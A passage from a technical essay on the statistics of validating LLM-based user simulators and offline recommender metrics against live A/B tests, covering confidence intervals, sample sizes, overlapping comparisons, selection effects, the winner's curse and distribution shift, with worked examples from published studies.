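A simulator that picks the better version in eight of its first ten deployed comparisons might be right 80% of the time in the long run, or it might be mediocre and have done well by chance. The more comparisons a team has, the better it can tell which is true. The intervals and sample sizes below come from standard formulas applied to published counts or invented examples, except where a study is named as the source.

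### Intervals for sign agreement

The usual 95% interval, which is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable on small samples. For 8 correct out of 10, it runs from 55% to 105%. For 10 out of 10, it has no width, which wrongly implies certainty that the simulator never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested several kinds of interval on artificial test results with known true success rates. Even with 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

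They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which were both much more reliable on small samples. If $\alpha$ is the observed sign agreement over $N$ comparisons and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\alpha + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}$$

For 8 correct out of 10, the interval is 49% to 94%, which is consistent with both chance and near-perfect accuracy. For 10 out of 10, it is 72% to 100%. The next table shows how the interval narrows with more comparisons if a simulator keeps getting 70% right.

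| Comparisons | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 40–89% |
| 20 | 14 | 48–85% |
| 50 | 35 | 56–81% |
| 100 | 70 | 60–78% |
| 400 | 280 | 65–74% |

A Bayesian interval combines the record with a prior assumption about which success rates are plausible. If every rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely, a record of 8 out of 10 gives an interval of 48% to 94% and a 97% probability that the simulator is better than a coin flip. A team that has seen many simulators fail should start from a more sceptical assumption, which would leave it less confident.

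### Beating a baseline

A team can also work out in advance how many comparisons it will need. Suppose it wants at most a 5% chance of being impressed by a simulator that is no better than the baseline, and an 80% chance of recognising one that is. If the baseline scores $b$ and the simulator's true agreement rate is $\alpha$, the team needs about

$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{b(1-b)} + 0.842\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}{\alpha - b}\right)^2$$

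| Simulator's true agreement | Against a coin (50%) | Against "always positive" (57%) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 153 | 1,672 |
| 70% | 37 | 86 |
| 80% | 15 | 26 |

The "always positive" rule scored 57% on the Amazon marketing tests studied by Hut and Masoero. A team that completes one deployed comparison a month would need about three years to show that a simulator with 70% accuracy does better than a coin flip, and seven to show that it does better than "always positive". Even then, the team would know only that the simulator has some skill, which may be less than the team's decisions require.

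With few comparisons, good simulators often fail the test. On 20 comparisons, a simulator must get 15 right to perform significantly better than chance at the 5% level, and one that is right 70% of the time has only a 42% chance of doing so. Failing this test on 20 comparisons is therefore weak evidence against a simulator.

The right-hand column is approximate because it treats the baseline's score as fixed. Both forecasters face the same tests, so the result depends on the tests where the simulator predicts a loss. If the Amazon simulator got 12 of 15 such predictions right, a coin would match or beat it 1.8% of the time. For 19 of 29, the figure is 6.8%. A study should therefore report how often its simulator was right when it predicted a loss. Pasula and colleagues report that, on tests with a clear winner, their simulator was right 94 of the 100 times it favoured the old page.

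Trying several simulators on the same tests makes a lucky success more likely. If four simulators guessed at random on 20 tests, the best would get at least 15 right about 8% of the time, compared with 2% for a single simulator. Benomar and colleagues tried four ways of asking simulated shoppers for their preferences. The best, in which each shopper saw both versions and rated them from 1 to 10, got 78% of 40 tests right when Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the shoppers. The same format got 70% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% with Claude Opus 4.5. With 40 tests, a score's standard error is about 7 or 8 percentage points, so some of the 78% may be luck, and new comparisons would show how much.

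### Ranking a handful of systems

Three systems have only six possible orders, so a simulator that ranks them at random has a 1 in 6 chance of a perfect rank correlation, and no result on three systems can pass a 5% test. With four systems, the chance of a perfect order is 1 in 24, which just passes, but a ranking with one pair of neighbours swapped fails. With five systems, a random order is within one swap of neighbours of perfect 4.2% of the time, so a simulator can make one such swap and still pass.

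Failures on a few systems are equally hard to interpret. The offline test at the Swiss news site ranked only one of three pairs correctly, but a random ranking would do that badly or worse half the time. The known bias towards popular stories is stronger evidence against the test than this ranking is.

Pearson correlations, such as the correlation of effects, also need more data than studies often have. The standard interval converts the correlation $r$ to

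$$z_r = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

adds and subtracts $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, where $n$ is the number of data points, and converts the two results back. A correlation of 0.5 from 12 systems is compatible with anything from −0.10 to 0.83. It would take 16 systems to rule out zero and 70 to rule out a correlation below 0.3. The method also assumes roughly normal data, so one terrible system that dominates the correlation can make even this interval misleading.

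### From 20 shops to 50 at Shopify

Two studies of the same simulator at Shopify, a platform that hosts online shops, show what a larger sample can add. In the simulator, language-model agents browse the old and new versions of a shop in a real web browser. Each agent has a profile based on the shop's traffic, with traits such as how much customers explore and how sensitive they are to price. The simulator compares the share of agents that add something to their cart in each version.

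*SimGym* (Castelo, Zanjani Foumani et al., February 2026) compared these predictions with what happened at 20 shops that had changed their visual theme. The live effect was the difference in add-to-cart rate before and after the switch, not the result of an A/B test, so the team excluded shops where promotions, seasons or price changes might have caused the difference. They also chose shops with measurable differences, which makes agreement easier by removing near-ties.

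Over two runs of the simulation, average agreement was 69%, or about 14 of the 20 shops. The interval is 48% to 85%, so the simulator may be no better than chance. In the better run, the simulator was right on 15 shops, which gives an interval of 53% to 89%. Reporting only that run would have made the simulator look significantly better than chance.

Castelo and colleagues also removed parts of the simulator to see which ones mattered. Without a memory of the pages they had visited, agents got stuck in loops and agreement fell to 55%, or about three fewer shops. Suppose the version without memory did worse on three shops and better on none. If memory made no difference, all three changes would still favour the version with memory one time in eight.

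In *SimGym*, the May 2026 follow-up, Li, Malik and colleagues used real A/B tests at 50 shops and let the agents see screenshots. Agreement was 77%. Resampling the shops gave an interval of 66% to 87%, and the Wilson interval is almost the same, at 64% to 86%. They ran every simulation twice but correctly counted 50 shops, not 100 results.

The simulator clearly did better than chance on these shops. The study doesn't report how often the new theme won, though, so we don't know how much better the simulator did, if at all, than a rule of always picking the new theme. If the new theme won at 65% of the shops, that rule's score would fall within the simulator's interval. The live results also cover only visitors who looked around but didn't browse deeply. Effects in this group correlated at 0.75 with effects among all visitors, so the simulator's agreement with whole-shop results might be lower.

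The larger sample was enough to settle whether memory matters. Removing memory lowered agreement from 77% to 42%, a loss of 17 or 18 shops, which is far too many to attribute to chance. Other differences remain uncertain. Removing the screenshots lowered agreement to 70%, a loss of only three or four shops. A team would need about 250 shops to have an 80% chance of confirming a 7-point gap, assuming that one version is right and the other wrong at 20% of shops.

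The same caution applies to comparisons between studies:

| Live tests | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Shopify, theme switches | about 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Amazon, clicks | 15 of 20 | 53–89% |
| Amazon, subscriptions | 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| Shopify, A/B tests | 77% of 50 | 64–86% |
| Amazon, marketing material | 47 of 67 | 58–80% |
| Squoosh, tests with a clear winner | 212 of 250 | 80–89% |

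The first five intervals all contain 70%. The simulators behind them may well differ in quality, but these scores aren't enough to show that, especially since some sets of tests were easier than others. Only the Squoosh result is clearly different from the others, and leaked results could explain it.

### Why more simulated users don't help

When live tests are scarce, adding more simulated shoppers is inexpensive and improves the predictions up to a point. Castelo and colleagues compared two runs of their simulator. With 50 agents per shop, the runs agreed on the direction of the effect at only about 51% of shops, so the predictions were almost entirely noise. With 700 agents, they agreed at about 73%.

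The improvement stops once the simulator's own bias is the main source of error. Suppose its bias varies between tests with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and that 1,000 simulated shoppers give an additional sampling error of 1 point. The typical total error is then

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12 \text{ points}$$

With 10,000 shoppers it falls to 0.59, with 100,000 to 0.51, and with a million to 0.50, which is the bias alone.

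In one run by Li and colleagues, agreement with live results rose from 67% with 50 agents per shop to 73% with 300, then barely changed up to 700. Benomar and colleagues found no gain from using their full set of 935 simulated shoppers instead of 100. Their simulator got 77–80% of click tests and 82–86% of subscription tests right with 100 shoppers, depending on how the team chose them, and 75% and 80% with all 935.

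Extra simulated users don't narrow the interval around the simulator's track record either, since its width depends on the number of live results.

### Comparisons that overlap

Twenty live results may provide less evidence than 20 independent ones if they share a control group. Suppose a shop tests four new pages against the same control group, which by chance contains unusually few buyers. All four pages will look better than they are. With equal-sized groups, sharing a control creates a correlation of 0.5 between the noise in any two measured effects. A simulator that tends to favour new pages could then be credited with four correct predictions because of a single chance error in the control group.

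Comparisons from the same release or period can also provide overlapping evidence. If a simulator doesn't account for Christmas shopping, its predictions may be wrong for every test that runs in December.

A standard formula estimates how much information remains. If $N$ comparisons come in equal groups of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being right on one comparison and being right on another in the same group, the effective sample size is

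$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

When $\rho$ is 0, every comparison counts in full. When it is 1, each group counts as a single comparison.

Suppose a team has 40 comparisons, eight from each of five releases, and the simulator got 28 right. If all 40 were independent, the interval for its accuracy would be 55% to 82%. With $\rho = 0.3$, the effective sample size is 13 and the interval widens to 43% to 88%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The team needs more releases, because testing more changes within the same five can never raise the effective sample size above $5/0.3 \approx 17$.

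A team with few groups can't estimate $\rho$ well. Bowyer and colleagues tested the usual correction, which widens the interval when results within a group tend to agree, and found it still unreliable on small samples. It is safer to try several plausible values of $\rho$ and check whether the conclusion holds for each.

The Squoosh result holds even if tests on the same site are correlated. Pasula and colleagues treated all 318 tests as independent and calculated an interval of 79.5% to 87.6% for their accuracy on three outcomes. With about eight tests per site, the 318 tests are equivalent to about 188 independent ones if the correlation within a site is $\rho = 0.1$, and about 103 if $\rho = 0.3$. With 103 independent tests, the interval would be 76% to 90%, still far above the 43% that the best constant rule scored.

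### Pairs made from the same few systems

The number of comparisons grows especially fast when a study compares every possible pair. Benomar and colleagues formed 4,950 pairs from 100 books. A simulator that misjudges one book badly can get up to 99 of those pairs wrong. For a simulator with no skill, the sign agreement over all 4,950 pairs varies as much as it would over about 217 independent pairs. By the same calculation, the 36 pairs formed from nine chatbots are equivalent to about 14 independent pairs.

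*KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) shows how this can affect a headline result. To test how well chatbots explain things, the researchers built a simulated learner that tracks which concepts it has understood. They compared it with 705 conversations in which paid participants learned about a maths problem or an expert question. Some participants tried three styles of explanation and others tried three chatbots. Since they were study participants and not customers, their ratings are again a substitute for deployment results.

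Lee and colleagues split participants by prior knowledge into novice, intermediate and advanced groups. Within each group, they checked whether the simulator and the participants agreed about which of two styles or chatbots was better on up to four measures: how much people learned, how well the explanations suited them, how overloaded they felt, and how they rated the conversation overall. The simulator agreed with participants on 27 of 37 comparisons for maths and 26 of 35 for expert questions. Treating the comparisons as independent, they calculated that random guessing would do this well only 0.3% of the time on either task.

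However, the 37 maths comparisons come from six groups of participants, each of which rated three alternatives. The three comparisons among those alternatives overlap, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. The same conversations also supply the results for all four measures. The team dropped 35 of the 72 possible comparisons because participants showed little preference in them.

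The study doesn't report how strongly the results within a group are correlated. If the correlation were $\rho = 0.3$, the 37 comparisons would provide as much information as about 14 or 15 independent ones, and coin flips would match the result about 4% of the time instead of 0.3%. The combined result from the two tasks would still be better than chance at the 1% level, so the simulator probably has some skill.

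The evidence that the new simulator is better than simpler ones is much weaker. The only measure available for all of the simulators was the overall rating, with 22 comparisons. The new simulator agreed with participants on 17 of these (77%), one more than the best alternative (73%).

### How noisy live results weaken a correlation

Random error in the live results makes a good simulator look worse, which also increases the number of comparisons needed. For correlations, the size of this effect depends on reliability, which is the share of the variation in measured effects that reflects real differences:

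$$R = \frac{\text{variance of true effects}}{\text{variance of true effects} + \text{variance of noise}}$$

If the errors in the simulation and the live tests are independent, the correlation that a study can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{live}} \times R_{\text{simulated}}}$$

Suppose the true effects of a shop's changes have a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points. With 100,000 visitors per version, the standard error is again about 0.088 points, so $R_{\text{live}}$ is about 0.25. Even if a simulator predicted every true effect exactly, its predictions would have an expected correlation of only about 0.5 with the measured effects. With a million visitors per version, the expected correlation rises to 0.87.

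The number of simulated users affects $R_{\text{simulated}}$. When Li and colleagues increased the number of simulated users per shop from 50 to 300, the correlation with live effects rose from 0.48 to 0.54 and then levelled off. Adding more can bring $R_{\text{simulated}}$ close to 1, but it doesn't change the noise in the live tests or the simulator's true correlation.

A team that knows both reliabilities can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by $\sqrt{R_{\text{live}} \times R_{\text{simulated}}}$. If the Shopify A/B tests had a reliability of 0.6 and the simulation's own noise were negligible, the observed 0.55 would correspond to 0.71. The ends of the interval are divided by the same number, so 0.32 to 0.72 becomes 0.41 to 0.93. The correction raises the estimate without making it more certain, and it overstates the simulator's skill if leaked results have given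 its forecasts some of the same noise as the live tests.

Noise also raises the number of comparisons needed for sign agreement. If the live results were always right, 13 comparisons would be enough to distinguish a simulator that picks the truly better version 82% of the time from one that guesses at random. With as much noise as in the Amazon marketing tests, it takes about 37.

A team can deal with noise in live tests by making the tests larger or running more of them. Suppose the simulator in the shop example has a true correlation of 0.7 and negligible noise of its own. With 100,000 visitors per version, the team should expect to observe a correlation of 0.35, and would need about 50 tests for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is above zero. With a million visitors per version, the expected observed correlation rises to 0.61, and about 16 tests would be enough. However, the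 16 large tests use 32 million visitors in total, compared with 10 million for the 50 small ones. If traffic is the main constraint and the shop has enough different changes to try, the team may need less traffic to check a simulator with many noisy comparisons than with a few precise ones.

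## Selection effects: which systems are deployed and which tests are counted

The intervals and sample sizes in the previous section are valid only if a team's deployed comparisons are representative of the choices it wants a simulator to make. These comparisons often aren't representative. Teams usually deploy candidates because they scored well offline, and researchers sometimes drop tests or metrics after seeing the results. Collecting more comparisons in the same way narrows the interval but doesn't remove the bias.

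### Deploying only the top scorers

Suppose a shop scores 200 new page designs in a simulator and runs live tests of the 20 with the highest scores. The simulator may be good at telling strong designs from weak ones, but these 20 all have high scores, so the live differences between them depend mostly on things the simulator misses. The correlation between scores and live effects will be lower among the 20 than among all 200, which statisticians call range restriction.

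Let $\rho$ be the correlation over all the candidates, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of the scores among deployed candidates divided by the standard deviation among all candidates. The correlation among the deployed ones is then

$$r = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2 + \rho^2u^2}}$$

If the scores follow a normal distribution, a true correlation of 0.7 shrinks as follows:

| Candidates deployed | $u$ | Correlation among them |
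|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Top half | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Top quarter | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Top tenth | 0.41 | 0.37 |

A team would need about 12 comparisons for an 80% chance of showing that the correlation is above zero if candidates were drawn at random, and about 44 if they were drawn from the top tenth.

The US Army Air Corps measured this effect during the Second World War by admitting 1,036 applicants to pilot training regardless of their scores on five aptitude tests. *Pilot Selection Methods* (Carretta and Ree, 2000) reports that the combined score correlated at 0.64 with the outcome of training. Among the 136 men who would have qualified under the usual rules, the correlation was only 0.18. The correlation for one test of physical coordination fell from 0.40 to −0.03. If the Air Corps had looked only at qualified men, it might have dropped a useful test.

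Selection can also make sign agreement uninformative. If a team deploys only the candidates that the simulator predicts will beat the current version, every prediction it can check is a win. The simulator's sign agreement will then be identical to that of a rule that always predicts a win for the new version, however many comparisons the team collects.

The simulator's false negatives can't be observed, because rejected candidates never run live. Even if the true correlation between offline scores and live results were 0.7, a little over half of the best tenth of candidates would fall outside the top tenth by offline score, so the shop would reject about 11 of its 20 best designs. Gilotte and colleagues could estimate false negative rates at Criteo only because all 39 versions had already run live.

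A team that knows $u$ can solve the formula for $\rho$, which is the standard correction described by Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. The correction assumes that live effects rise linearly with the score, with equal scatter around the line at every score. The relationship may not be linear. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments and found that offline improvements brought diminishing returns. If live systems behave similarly, the correlation among top scorers will be even lower than the formula predicts, and the corrected figure will still be too low.

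Corrections can also be too large. HumRRO's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance?* describes the psychologist Sackett's argument that hiring research has systematically overcorrected for range restriction. Correcting a result also adds no information. If a correlation of 0.37 comes from 20 designs in the top tenth, its 95% interval is −0.09 to 0.70, and the correction widens that to −0.21 to 0.92.

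Some researchers object to correcting the correlation for selection, because organisations never choose from a completely unscreened pool. The right correlation depends on how the simulator will be used. A team choosing between finalists needs the uncorrected correlation, while a team judging the simulator as a first filter needs the correlation over everything it filters. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks the people who were admitted.

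### Deploying the best and the worst

Testing only extreme candidates inflates the correlation instead. If a team deploys the top tenth and the bottom tenth by offline score, $u$ is about 1.8, and a true correlation of 0.3 looks like 0.49. Sign agreement also rises, because most pairs now differ by a lot.

Peska and Vojtas (2020), in *Off-line vs. On-line Evaluation of Recommender Systems in Small E-commerce*, used a design of this kind at a Czech travel agency. They scored 800 variants of a recommender on 18 offline metrics, which often disagreed. For 547 of the variants, no other variant was better across seven representative metrics. The agency had too little traffic to test many of them, so the researchers picked 12, mostly the best or worst on some metric. Over a month, 4,287 users clicked on 928 recommendations.

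The results depended on how many tours a user had already viewed. Among newer users, variants that did well on ranking metrics tended to get more clicks, while those that recommended mostly unseen tours tended to get fewer. Among users who had viewed 16 or more tours, both relationships reversed.

One of the ranking metrics, AUC, is the chance that a variant ranks a tour the user viewed above one they didn't. For users with one to five viewed tours, the published figures give a Spearman correlation of about 0.44 between AUC and click-through rate. With 12 variants, the uncertainty interval is roughly −0.2 to 0.8.

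Choosing extreme variants may have raised such correlations above their values for all 800 variants. The increase is probably smaller than in the example above, since a variant that was extreme on one metric was often ordinary on others. Noise also lowers the correlations, because each variant received only about 77 clicks. The five variants that relied on tour descriptions all had lower AUCs than the other seven, so the correlation is weak evidence about choosing between similar variants.

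Peska and Vojtas also fitted a regression to predict click-through rates from the offline metrics and the number of tours a user had viewed. When they predicted each data point from a regression fitted to the others, it explained 42% of the variation. But the 36 points came from 12 variants in three groups of users, so the data used for fitting always included the left-out variant's results in the other two groups. The number of viewed tours also predicts clicks regardless of the variant. In a second live test, the variants that the regression predicted would do well got a click-through rate of 0.69%, compared with 0.64% for the best variant from the first test, but the difference was not statistically significant.

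A team that can test only a few candidates should space them across the range of scores or draw them at random. If it has already tested candidates with extreme scores, it can report the regression slope. Choosing candidates by their scores changes how spread out the points are, but doesn't change the slope on average if the relationship is a straight line.

### Leaving out inconclusive tests

Many live tests end without a clear winner, and studies often leave them out. The first Shopify study chose shops with measurable differences, and Wang and colleagues' metrics scored higher on pairs with a significant live difference. Leaving out inconclusive tests is fair if the claim concerns large effects. A team that only wants to know whether its simulator would catch a serious drop in sales learns little from tests in which sales barely moved.

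A study that counts only changes with large live effects can overstate how often the simulator will be right about a new candidate, whose live effect nobody knows yet. Suppose 40 of 100 changes have large effects and the simulator gets 36 of these right, while the other 60 have tiny effects and it gets 30 right. A study that drops the tiny effects will report 90% agreement, but on the next 100 changes of the same kind the simulator will be right about 66 times.

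One remedy is to sort tests by something the team knows beforehand, such as the size of the simulated effect. If the simulator has been right 90% of the time when it predicted a change of more than one percentage point, the team can apply that figure the next time it predicts a change that large. The team can't do the same with a score restricted to large live changes, such as the 84% that Williams and colleagues report for misbehaviour in chatbots. The team can also have the simulator predict which tests will be inconclusive and score it on every test, as Pasula and colleagues did.

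### Reporting the best of many metrics

A metric that picks winners by coin flip has a 1.9% chance of being right on at least 10 of 12 tests. If a researcher tries 36 such metrics, and their guesses are independent, the chance that at least one does this well is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0193)^{36} \approx 0.50$$

To keep the chance of such a fluke below 5%, the researcher would have to require 12 out of 12. Real metrics overlap, so 36 of them amount to fewer than 36 independent attempts, which makes the risk somewhat smaller. But researchers can also try several simulators, prompts and live outcomes, which raises it again. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2019) note in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* that one experiment may track tens to thousands of metrics, and that even experts often look only at the significant ones.

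Luck matters less when metrics are tested on more pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried 36 metrics, but on 114 pairs. If all 36 guessed at random, the best would typically score about 60%, so luck can't explain a score of 94%.

With few tests, researchers can hold some back, choose a metric using the rest, and then report its score on the held-out group. A useless metric that was right on 10 of the first 12 tests has only a 1.9% chance of doing as well on 12 more. Holding tests back leaves fewer for choosing the metric, and the held-out tests work only once. If the researchers adjust the metric after seeing its held-out score and then try again, they are using those tests to choose the metric too.

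New deployments provide fresh tests if the team freezes its simulator and predictions before each deployment starts. The team should also choose in advance which live outcome to measure and what rule to use for excluding tests. Otherwise, it could keep its prediction unchanged but pick whichever live outcome happened to match.

### Why winners look better than they are

Selection distorts live results too. In the shop example, version B truly raises the purchase rate by 0.08 percentage points. With 100,000 visitors per version, a test is significant only if it measures a gain of at least 0.17 points, more than twice the true gain. About 15% of such tests would be significant and positive, and they would show an average gain of 0.22 points, an overstatement known as the winner's curse. With a million visitors per version, the average gain among significant tests would be about 0.09 points.

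Deng and colleagues demonstrated the problem by randomly splitting the traffic of each of 1,026 past experiments into two halves. They kept the 168 experiments in which the first half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1. The effects measured in the second half, which was not used for selection, tended to be closer to zero than those in the first, and the gap was larger in experiments with smaller samples.

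Kessler (2024), in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated the combined effect of features that Amazon launched in 2023 and found that, after correcting for selection, the total was nearly 60% smaller than the sum of the measured effects. This figure comes from a statistical model that assumes true effects are normally distributed, and Kessler didn't remeasure the features.

The correction shrinks each measured effect towards the average of past effects. If that average is zero, the corrected effect is the measured effect multiplied by the reliability of the live tests. Reliability was about a quarter for the shop's tests with 100,000 visitors per version, so a measured gain of 0.22 points becomes about 0.05. This is too low for B, but these corrected estimates are right on average over many changes if the assumptions hold.

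Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, had better evidence from 167 experiments that Meta had repeated on new samples. Simple shrinkage predicted the repeat results with 12% less error than the original measurements did. A version that shrinks unusually large effects less reduced the error by 21%.

The winner's curse can also bias a check of effect sizes. If a team compares simulated and measured effects only for its significant wins, a correct prediction of B's true gain would appear about 64% too low, and one that exaggerated the gain by a factor of 2.7 would appear exactly right. The team should include losing and inconclusive tests, or measure the winners again on new users.

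Offline scores are also subject to the winner's curse. The highest simulated score is probably due in part to error, so the candidate with that score will tend to perform worse than predicted, even if the simulator is unbiased over all candidates.

Correction matters mainly when a team needs to forecast how much the winner will gain. Uncorrected measurements worked well for choosing a version in the simulations in *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026). Suppose the shop launches C, whose true purchase rate is 4.04%, because a test measured it at 4.15%. The measurement overstates C's rate by 0.11 points and the rate of the best version, B, by 0.07. *Valuing Winners* shows that the difference between these errors always equals the regret, which is the purchase rate lost by not launching the best version, here 0.04 points.

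The winner's curse may have affected the travel agency's results. Its best variant had a click-through rate of 1.12% in the first live test, among users with one to five viewed tours, and 0.64% in the second. The two tests may have covered different mixes of users, but we would expect a fall after picking the highest of 12 noisy rates.

### Deploying some candidates at random

The most direct remedy for range restriction is to deploy some candidates regardless of their scores, as the Air Corps did. Suppose the shop tests its 10 highest-scoring designs and 10 drawn at random from the other 190. If two of the random ten beat the current version, the best estimate is that 38 of the 190 would beat it. The 95% interval is wide, from about 11 to 97, but the shop would have no estimate without the random draw.

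Each randomly drawn design represents 19 designs, so it should count 19 times as much as each of the top 10 in any statistic about all 200. This weighting follows the same principle as importance weighting, and it works only if the team records each design's chance of selection. The team can also divide the candidates into bands by score and draw a few at random from each, which guarantees results from across the range of scores and makes the slope easier to estimate.

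Testing rejected designs can harm users as well as reduce sales. If a typical rejected design lowers the purchase rate by 0.1 percentage points, testing it on 100,000 visitors loses 100 purchases, or $500 at $5 each. Ten such designs would cost $5,000, and a single design as bad as version E would cost $3,000. The lost purchases also reflect visitors who had more trouble finding what they wanted, on pages the team already had some reason to think were worse. In the Air Corps experiment, only about a quarter of the men completed their training.

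A team can limit the harm by giving randomly chosen candidates less traffic and stopping a test when the results are clearly bad, though smaller tests are noisier. If a candidate could seriously hurt somebody, the team should exclude it before the random draw, but the results will then provide no direct evidence about whether the exclusion was right.

Companies also have to train and maintain every model they deploy. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, reduced this work at the German online shop OTTO. They trained one recommender with an extra input that controls how much it prioritises predicting clicks over predicting orders, so a single model can act as many different recommenders. For two weeks in 2024, they served five settings to randomly assigned groups, each with a fifth of the users and about 5.3 million impressions.

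Their offline metrics were recall at 20 and order density, which is the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that shoppers went on to order. They tested four relationships:

| Offline metric | Live outcome | Slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Click-through rate | 0.90 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Order density | Orders per click | 1.26 | 0.33 to 2.19 |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.97 |
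| Recall | Orders per click | −0.20 | −0.37 to −0.04 |

A 1% increase in recall therefore went with a 0.9% increase in the click-through rate and a 0.2% fall in orders per click. Overall, settings that favoured clicks led to more units sold.

The team avoided several of the problems above by deploying a range of five settings and reporting results from all of them. But the intervals are narrow because the analysis treats 26.5 million impressions as separate observations, even though the offline metrics took only five values. The five settings also lie along a single trade-off, in which recall rises as order density falls. Any other metric that rose steadily across them would have predicted clicks too. The results support using recall to tune this model, but they are much weaker evidence that a different algorithm with higher recall would get more clicks.

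Wilm and Normann propose giving single-goal recommenders a second goal that pushes the model towards scoring every product equally. This would let a team test models of widely varying quality, but some users would get recommendations that the team had deliberately made worse.

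## Distribution shift: how far and how long a validation holds

A simulator's track record comes from past versions and past users, so it supports trust in the next prediction only if the next case resembles those. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a team validated its simulator and those in which the team uses it. The users or their purposes may change, the same users may start to respond differently, or the new version may be unlike any that the team has checked. More comparisons from the old conditions give a more certain estimate of the simulator's accuracy in those conditions, but they can't show whether that accuracy still holds.

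### A different mix of users

Suppose a shop redesigns its home page. Its simulator predicts that the redesign will raise the purchase rate by 2 percentage points among new users and lower it by 1 point among returning users, and both predictions are exactly right. If new users make up a share $w$ of visitors, the overall effect is

$$2w - (1-w) = 3w - 1$$

During the live test half of the visitors are new, so the effect is +0.5 points and the shop adopts the redesign. Later the shop stops advertising, and new users fall to a fifth of visitors. The effect is now −0.4 points, so the shop would sell more with the old page. The effect becomes negative when new users make up less than a third of visitors, even if both groups behave as before and the simulator is right about each of them.

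The shop can guard against this by reweighting, which means averaging the groups' predicted effects, weighted by each group's expected share of future visitors. Reweighting fails if the shop misjudges its future audience, or if visitors within a group respond differently and their mix changes. For example, returning users might include bargain hunters who dislike the redesign and regulars who don't mind it, and a sale would change their proportions. Reweighting also can't cover a group the old tests never included. For a group they barely included, the weights become so large that the estimate is mostly noise.

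A team can also check the simulator separately for each segment of users. Zhao and colleagues group shoppers by past activity, inclination to buy and number of product categories viewed, then compare simulated and real behaviour within each group. An average can hide large differences between groups. In the customer-service study by Seshadri and colleagues, the simulated success rate was about right for one group of speakers but more than 10 points too high for another. If a company validated that simulator with the first group and then gained as many users from the second, the error in the overall rate would grow to about 5 points.

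Segment checks need a lot of traffic. The estimate for a segment with a fifth of the users has a standard error about 2.2 times that of the whole test. A team that checks 20 segments at the 5% level should also expect about one false alarm, even if the simulator is right about all of them.

### The same people, responding differently

Reweighting can't correct for a change in the effect within a group. A discount banner might win its live test because it is new, then lose its appeal once shoppers have seen it for a month.

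Hidasi and Czapp measured how quickly behaviour drifts by counting how often users moved between two items in a sequence new to the log. The daily rate of these new transitions fell at first but levelled off at a fairly high value. They therefore object to the common practices of picking test interactions at random and holding back each user's last one. Both let a recommender train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict, which makes the test easier than real use.

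A stricter test uses only data from a later period. It covers whatever changed between the two periods, but not what will change next. The length of history also matters. Hidasi and Czapp compared a neural network with a simpler method that looks up similar past sessions. The neural network's recall at 5 was 5.7% higher than the simpler method's with the full training log, but 29.6% lower with only the last 14 days. A team that validated its offline test with one length of history can't assume the same recommender would win with another.

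### Feedback loops

A recommender's choices determine much of the data it later learns from, and they may also change what people like. A fixed log can't show either process, because it contains only responses to what the old system recommended. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites earlier work in which new models trained or evaluated on such a log correlated strongly with the model that produced it.

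*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a loop on a short-video platform. For about a week in 2022, the platform ran a campaign to reduce late-night viewing among a random 10% of its users. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. The boost stopped for each user after one such video. Late-night use nevertheless rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and the increase in use lasted for weeks after the campaign.

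Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content, and learned to show them more when they watched the reminders. An evaluation based on the earlier log would have had few views of such videos by these users. Random assignment shows that the campaign increased use, but the explanation depends on less direct evidence, such as later changes in people's feeds. The effect is also surprisingly large, given that only 18% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

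Krauth and colleagues studied feedback loops in six simulated environments. In each, they collected initial ratings for randomly chosen pairs of users and items, and scored eleven recommenders on these ratings offline. Each recommender then repeatedly suggested items to simulated users and retrained on their ratings. Each recommender's "online" result was the average rating of everything it had recommended. Two offline metrics, NDCG and the typical error in predicted ratings, tracked this result in all six environments.

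One exception was an environment where users came to like a topic more when they saw more of it. A recommender that gave everyone the most popular items had almost the same NDCG as random recommendations, yet it ended with a much higher average rating. By then, users' average liking for two topics had risen from about 3 to more than 4.5 on a five-point scale. When tastes were fixed, the same recommender did no better than random. Another recommender, AutoRec, started barely better than random but soon matched the best, once it could learn from ratings of its own recommendations. The ranking also depended on how much data the recommenders started with. Bayes MF did better than the related SGD MF when both started with 100,000 ratings, but finished behind it when they started with 1,000.

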